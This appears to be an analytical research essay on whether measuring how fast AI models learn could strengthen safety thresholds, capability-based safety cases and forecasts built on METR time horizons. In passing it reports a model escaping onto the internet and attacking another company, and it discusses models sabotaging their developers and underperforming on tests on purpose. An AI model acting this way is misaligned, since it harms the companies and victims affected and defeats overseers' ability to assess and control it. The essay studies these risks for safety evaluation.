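Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by misaligned systems (those with goals their developers did not intend), and for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies two levels, High and Critical, to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also added research categories for abilities such as self-replication and preventing a shutdown. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has risk tiers for loss of control.

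The table is a rough attempt to sort the skills involved by when a system could learn them.

| Capability | What training can supply | What a system may have to learn during the project |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned system | Programming, planning, general knowledge of AI companies | How this particular company works |
| Automated AI research | Writing code, running standard experiments | Which new ideas work on models that did not exist during training |
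| Help with existing chemical or biological weapons | Existing knowledge | Very little |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Published science | The results of original development |
| Serious cyberattacks | Common weaknesses and tools | Anything unusual about the target |

Learning during a project matters least for the threshold on existing weapons. A model can meet that threshold by giving significant help to people with a basic technical background, so it needn't work alone. The threshold for novel weapons requires a model that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, whose work includes problems nobody has solved.

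For sabotage, Anthropic requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge, because much of the danger comes from the system's position within a company. A company that relies heavily on a model and gives it access to sensitive assets has already removed many obstacles that an outsider would face.

Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. In the second, AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (a factor of 3 from more computation and 3 from better algorithms), a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81, as two normal years would.

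Replacing every researcher would require models to handle the least predictable parts of research, but doubling the pace might not. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose 60% of the work is routine and AI does it ten times as fast. The work as a whole then goes 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 2.5, because people still do the other 40%. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Still, a model that learned nothing during a project could bring a company much of the way to this threshold.

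### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

A long project gives a system many chances to get stuck. Suppose that each step has a probability q of requiring a skill the system lacks, and that the system acquires a missing skill in time with probability ℓ. If one unsolved obstacle ends the project, the chance of completing n steps is

$$P = \left[1 - q(1-\ell)\right]^n$$

| System | q | ℓ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
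|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot learn | 2% | 0 | 82% | 13% | Practically 0 |
| Fast learner | 2% | 90% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| Cannot learn, but has broader training | 0.2% | 0 | 98% | 82% | 14% |

With the same training, the fast learner is only slightly ahead on a ten-step task but about six times as likely to finish a hundred-step one. The exact figures mean little, because real obstacles aren't independent and a system can often find a way around one. But short tasks hide the value of learning, since there is little time for anything to go wrong.

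A fixed test mostly measures the skills a system already has. A developer might find that a model lacks a skill it would need for sabotage, then deploy it with a memory that persists between sessions. If the model learns quickly and its notes don't deteriorate, it could pick up the missing skill months later from internal documents or its own failed attempts, and the test result would no longer be accurate.

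Fixed tests also run out of difficult tasks. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, the evaluation group METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On difficult tasks Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. These look more like errors of judgement than gaps in knowledge. An experienced colleague would learn from being corrected. Whether such errors keep a model from finishing a long project could depend on how quickly it does the same.

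### Skills that developers can buy in advance

In the table, broader training helps exactly as much as fast learning. A system that rarely meets an unfamiliar obstacle has little need to learn. Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI* why developers can afford to train so broadly. They can train a model on common office tasks at enormous cost and spread that cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill costs $100 million and the model uses it a billion times, each use costs ten cents. A person who had to read every public software repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, because a human life is too short and one person can work on only one project at a time.

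Patel also sees limits to this approach. A model can learn by trial and error only if it already has some chance of finding the right answer, because otherwise there is no success for training to reinforce. Some jobs also bring daily problems far from anything in the training data. He thinks software engineering is one of them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

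His argument is about paid work and applies only partly to harmful projects. Developers have no commercial reason to pay experts for examples of sabotage. But harmful projects can consist largely of ordinary tasks such as programming and reading documents, so a model trained for office work would need only near transfer to do much of the work. Training for a legitimate job is less likely to have covered obstacles specific to the harmful part, such as avoiding detection.

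Fast learning could also result from a dangerous capability, whereas the argument about obstacles treats it as a requirement. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. If that worked, models that learn slowly would build models that learn quickly. Patel leaves open whether models without human-level sample efficiency could do this.

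There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic's threshold also uses a doubling, although the policy adds other conditions. This evidence doesn't show that slow learners can speed up research this much. The newest models need vast amounts of training data, but they also learn unfamiliar games quickly in context, and nobody has measured how much of their contribution to research depends on that ability.

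### Faster attacks with familiar weaknesses

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed more of these attacks since September, in several sectors of the economy. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools gave attackers no capability they would typically have lacked without them, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

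This is good evidence that a machine can cause serious harm without learning as well as a person. An attacker who tries familiar weaknesses against thousands of organisations needs only a few to have neglected their defences. In terms of the earlier formula, the attacker is making many short attempts rather than trying to complete one project of a thousand steps, and a system that gets stuck can move on to the next target. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a thousand independent attempts yield about ten successes.

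The finding is weaker evidence about what the best models could do. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which are some months behind the frontier. The agency also noted that the attacks were noisy and easy to detect, and quieter, more original attacks would be less likely to appear in its records. It credits the agents with learning instantly from their failures, so learning may have contributed to the speed. Presumably the agents were mostly working out which known method suited a target, much as a reasoning model works out which block is the key, but the published findings don't separate the effect of this choice of methods from the advantage of never getting tired.

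In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

By July, an OpenAI model had already exploited a previously undiscovered flaw in OpenAI's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, according to Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune (2026). Wildeford argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. The article also raised the possibility that the threshold requires a more severe kind of vulnerability. OpenAI has said that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

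Finding a new flaw doesn't necessarily require a new skill. A locksmith can open an unfamiliar lock using methods learned years ago, and a model trained to find software flaws can find ones that nobody has reported. AI already helps defenders do this on a large scale. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) mentions that the developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. The July incident therefore shows that a model could do something new and harmful, but not whether it had to learn anything new to do it. Finding out would require a record of the model's earlier attempts and what changed between them.

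### Safety claims that rest on limited capability

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Anthropic's policy allows an early safety case about sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for other evidence too, such as monitoring, limits on access, and signs that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

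Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claimed that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

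METR had accepted similar arguments before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because the models lacked certain capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, again because the model wasn't capable enough, though it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Such an argument was harder to make by November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

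Evidence about learning speed would help to show how long a claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill can remain true. Suppose two models each succeed in 5% of attempts at a harmless task that stands in for the skill. After 20 rounds of practice with memory, one succeeds in 7% and the other in 70%. Both would get the same result on a fixed test, but the developer should be much less confident that the model at 70% will still lack the skill a few months after release.

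The developer would also have to compare the curve with the amount of practice the model will get in use. Suppose a model needs 5,000 hours of practice to acquire a skill. A thousand copies that each work ten hours a day and share their notes would accumulate 10,000 hours in one day. Copies repeat much of each other's experience, so the total overstates how much they learn, but a slow learner can still become capable quickly if enough copies practise at once. The test should therefore use the memory, the number of copies and the access to information that the developer plans to allow.

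A fast learning curve can weaken a safety claim more than a slow one can strengthen it, because poor learning may reflect the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. A misaligned model might also perform badly on purpose, and Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its assessment. Testers could make a slow curve more convincing by trying several harnesses, offering useful hints, and fine-tuning the model on examples of the task. If the model still scores near 5%, it probably lacks the skill and isn't close to acquiring it.

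Quick learning of grid games would be weak evidence that a model could quickly learn AI research or covert sabotage, since this would require far transfer between very different tasks. If a harmful project needs only skills the model already has, a flat learning curve is no reassurance.

### Do developers test learning speed?

Anthropic's policy defines none of its four thresholds by how quickly a model learns. OpenAI's named categories likewise describe what a model can do, such as carry out cyberattacks or improve AI systems. Developers collect some relevant data. For example, OpenAI published its own ARC-AGI-3 results in July 2026, but used them to argue about the benchmark's harness rather than its model's safety. It is unclear whether any developer uses a separate test of learning speed to support a safety claim.

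Some existing tests probably measure how quickly a model learns, but only indirectly. A model that works on an open-ended research problem for several days has to learn from its results, but its final score combines what it knew at the start with what it learned during the task. Recording performance at intervals and running a control copy of the model without notes would begin to separate the two.

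Developers have a practical reason to want such a measure. A commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to distinguish one model from another. Learning tests can saturate too, as ARC-AGI-3 did within eight months. But their designers can keep making new tasks, and practice curves would still show how quickly each model improved when two models reach the same final score.

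Outsiders might find the results hard to check. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card, which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic gave METR much more access in the autumn of 2026. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. A curve showing how fast a model learns to do AI research might well be redacted for the same reason.

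## Can learning curves help forecast dangerous capability?

Forecasters mostly predict when AI systems could run long projects alone by extrapolating the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures what a system can do when tested. A learning curve could add an estimate of what the system will be able to do after practice, but nobody has yet shown that this makes forecasts more accurate.

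### How METR estimates a time horizon

The measure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the team fitted a logistic curve:

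$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, h is the agent's time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than h. If the factor is five, an agent with an h of two hours succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

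A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task on which an agent always fails is useless unless the agent learns from its failures.

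Horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes. Few of the tasks were long enough to measure much higher horizons. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

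In November, METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, though most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
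|---|---|---|
| First paper, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of this variation comes from the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the newer set gives 131. Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through this easier range in roughly 2024, so trends that include that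 period probably overstate how fast models were improving.

Even people who know the measure well have misjudged the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). A horizon of a 40-hour work week in November would match her 80th percentile, although the tasks had changed in the meantime.

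### Newcomers and maintainers

METR designs its tasks so that outsiders can do them, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knew the project would be faster. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix a small set of real issues from METR's own code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects that the published trend therefore holds only when AI is compared with people who are new to the work.

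If the correct baseline makes every horizon k times shorter, and horizons double every D months, each milestone arrives later by

$$\Delta = D \log_2 k$$

If the doubling time D is 3.6 months, using maintainers instead of contractors as the human baseline makes the forecast date of every milestone 8 to 15 months later. At the older doubling time of 207 days, the delay is 16 to 28 months.

Other choices also move the date. The human times are averages of successful attempts only, and just 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

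The largest gap is between benchmark tasks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with internal data published by OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the two internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes.

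| Change to the baseline | Factor | Shift in the date, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4 months either way |
| Require 80% success | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 months later |
| Use maintainers instead of contractors | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months later |
| Use OpenAI's internal work | 33 | 18 months later |

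These shifts overlap and shouldn't be added together. Part of Naam's gap, for example, probably exists because OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam also inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability instead of measuring them directly. The formula assumes that k stays constant, but Naam finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the delay grow too. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but he couldn't test whether METR's stronger participants attempted the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than they appear to be.

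Familiarity could also speed up progress. In a comment on the first paper, Samuel Albanie predicted that horizons would soon jump above the trend, because long tasks depend more on background information and developers would give models more of it. Horizons jumped with o3, and Albanie counted the prediction as correct. But METR's tasks need little background information, so the jump is poor evidence for his explanation.

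### Do agents still gain less from extra time?

A forecaster can use a time horizon to judge how hard a task an agent can do, but not how much the agent gains from working longer. METR's RE-Bench tested this in 2024 by giving people and agents the same seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. However, the 32 hours covered several attempts, so part of the human lead came from picking the best attempt rather than from learning.

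Agents can now do much harder work than in 2024. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published less flattering figures in November. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

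Neither set of figures shows how the same agent's performance on the same task changes with more time. No one seems to have published a repeat of RE-Bench's comparison with late-2026 models, so it is unclear whether people still gain more from extra time than agents do.

### Forecasting ARC-AGI-3 from its own early scores

ARC-AGI-3 makes it possible to check how well a measure of learning speed can itself be forecast. A logistic curve assumes that the log odds of the score rise in a straight line over time. The best score was 0.50% in March and 7.78% on 9 July, or −5.29 and −2.47 in log odds. If the March score is dated to the 25th, that is a gain of 2.82 in 106 days, or 0.0266 a day. The 56 days to 3 September, when ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's result, add another 1.49:

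$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-2.47+1.49)}} \approx 27\%$$

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A forecaster who used different early scores would have made a very different prediction:

| Scores used | Forecast for 3 September |
|---|---|
| March (0.50%) and 1 June (1.5%) | 7% |
| March and 9 July (7.78%) | 27% |
| March and 24 July (30.16%) | 66% |

The last forecast is only about three percentage points too high for the standard harness. That is partly luck, because a two-parameter curve can pass through any two data points, and a single new model moved the forecast from 27% to 66% in 15 days.

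The 27% forecast was 36 points below the score with the standard harness, and changing the harness added another 37 points. About half of the gap between 27% and 99.9% therefore came from the harness change rather than a better model.

Squaring efficiency to get the score explains very little of the forecast's error. Suppose the models had finished every level and lost credit only by using too many actions. Their efficiency would be the square root of their score, or 7% in March and 28% in July. Extending that trend gives an efficiency of 48% in September and therefore a score of 23%, which makes the forecast slightly worse. The actual effect of squaring is probably even smaller, because early models mostly lost credit by failing to finish levels.

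The effect of the cutoff on actions is harder to assess. If every unfinished level were given 4%, the most it could have earned after the cutoff, the March score would rise to 4.5% and the July score to 11.5%. The September forecast would fall to 18%, because the trend from March to July would be flatter. Only new runs without the cutoff could show how many later levels it kept models from reaching. The original method would have predicted 62.7% only if the July score had been 18% instead of 7.78%.

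The choice of scale also affects forecasts. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. For example, Astra's gain from the adapter is much smaller than its whole rise from March to September with the standard harness when measured in percentage points (37 against 62), but larger in log odds (6.4 against 5.8). A forecaster may therefore see progress speeding up on one of these scales and slowing down on the other.

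### What a learning curve could add

A contractor who stays with a project eventually becomes as fast as a maintainer, so the factor of 5 to 18 roughly measures how much people gain by learning one codebase. A forecaster would want to know whether agents gain as much. An experimenter could measure an agent's horizon on its first issues in an unfamiliar codebase, let it work on 50 more with its memory switched on, and measure the horizon again on new issues.

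Suppose two agents both start with a four-hour horizon. After practice, one has not improved and the other has reached 20 hours. The second agent's gain equals about eight months of progress at the recent rate, and it would happen without a new model release.

The time horizon already reflects some learning during the task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem and the agent has to remember what it has tried. In samples of failed attempts read by Kwa and colleagues, an early version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating actions that hadn't worked in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. However, o1 was failing on harder tasks, and it gave up too early in half of its failures. Better use of mistakes probably helped to lengthen horizons, but a single success rate doesn't separate the effect of learning during the task from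 that of skill the agent already had.

A learning curve could also help estimate how well a model performs on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Developers train models heavily on work that software can check automatically, and most of METR's original tasks can be checked this way. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they know enough about it and get exact feedback. METR's November update included tasks without such feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

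Models have made some progress at designing tests. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. A practice curve would show more than these ratings. If METR's staff explained why they rejected each design, and a model's tenth was useful, its first attempt would have been a poor guide to what it could do as a colleague. If the tenth was as bad as the first, the weakness would probably last at least until a new model came out.

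### Learning speed in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research rely heavily on time horizons. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the project's model, which estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Current forecasts that treat sample efficiency or continual learning as a separate parameter are hard to find, so we don't know how much the published dates depend on either.

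A simple calculation suggests that the effect could be large. Take a horizon of one work month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, as a rough milestone. Getting there from 40 hours takes about 2.1 doublings, or seven months at the recent rate. Counting from Astra's appearance in September 2026, the milestone would arrive in spring 2027. If the work requires the speed of an experienced insider and agents can't learn on the job, the factor of 5 to 18 postpones it to between the end of 2027 and summer 2028. If agents learn a codebase as well as people do, most of that delay disappears, though they would still need time to practise. On these assumptions, the learning parameter is worth up to 15 months, about twice the time from 40 hours to the milestone itself. (The original trend put the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, against newcomers.)

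Learning speed could also affect how much automated AI research accelerates itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The evidence that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic made Davidson much more confident in the first step. He is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow progress later.

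Davidson's steps have no separate term for learning speed, but it would affect the first two. Research constantly raises problems missing from the training data, so a model that learns faster supplies more useful labour than a slower one with the same benchmark score. It may also need fewer experiments. If one system needs 100 experiments to find an improvement and another needs 50, the second finds twice as many improvements with the same computing power. A forecast that omits learning speed could therefore predict a shortage of computing power too early.

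This is a reason to measure learning speed on research itself. A score on grid games can't replace that measurement, because nobody knows how many fewer research experiments a model needs when its ARC-AGI-3 score rises from 60% to 90%.

### Does learning speed predict real work?

No study has shown that a system's speed at learning unfamiliar games predicts how well it works on its own in the world, and the available evidence gives little reason to assume so. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, score 98% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in their best harnesses, so near-perfect results on unfamiliar games are not enough for this kind of work. But because all six models failed, the pass-or-fail result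 can't show whether the faster learners came closer.

The ranking of models also changes with the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra held the record on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, and it led Epoch's general capability index. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 on the software engineering part of the index, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. One model is very little evidence, but it shows that the best score on unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee the best score on software.

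Performance on real work is also hard to predict from tests of finished skill. METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written code meant to fix issues from the SWE-bench benchmark. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic pass rate, after adjusting for how often they accepted code written by people. The acceptance rate also seemed to rise more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year, although METR calls that result shaky. A learning-speed measure would therefore be useful if it improved on existing forecasts, even if its predictions were imperfect.

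Psychologists call such an improvement incremental validity. Suppose that time horizons correlate 0.80 with performance on real projects, learning speed correlates 0.75 with it, and the two measures correlate r with each other. Together they explain this share of the variation in performance:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.80^2 + 0.75^2 - 2(0.80)(0.75)\,r}{1-r^2}$$

Time horizons alone explain 64% of the variance. If the correlation between time horizons and learning speed (r) is 0.9, adding learning speed raises the figure only to 64.5%, even though learning speed looks like an excellent predictor by itself. If r is 0.5, the figure rises to 80%. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so r is probably high when a study pools several years of models. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, but only a few frontier models are released that close together.

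A convincing study would record learning curves and time horizons when each model came out, publish its predictions, and compare them months later with how the models did on long projects inside real organisations. It would have to use the same harness for the tests and the projects, or measure the effect of changing it. Researchers can't test predictions of dangerous capability by letting models attempt harmful projects, so they would need harmless projects with similar obstacles, and would have to argue separately that the results carry over.
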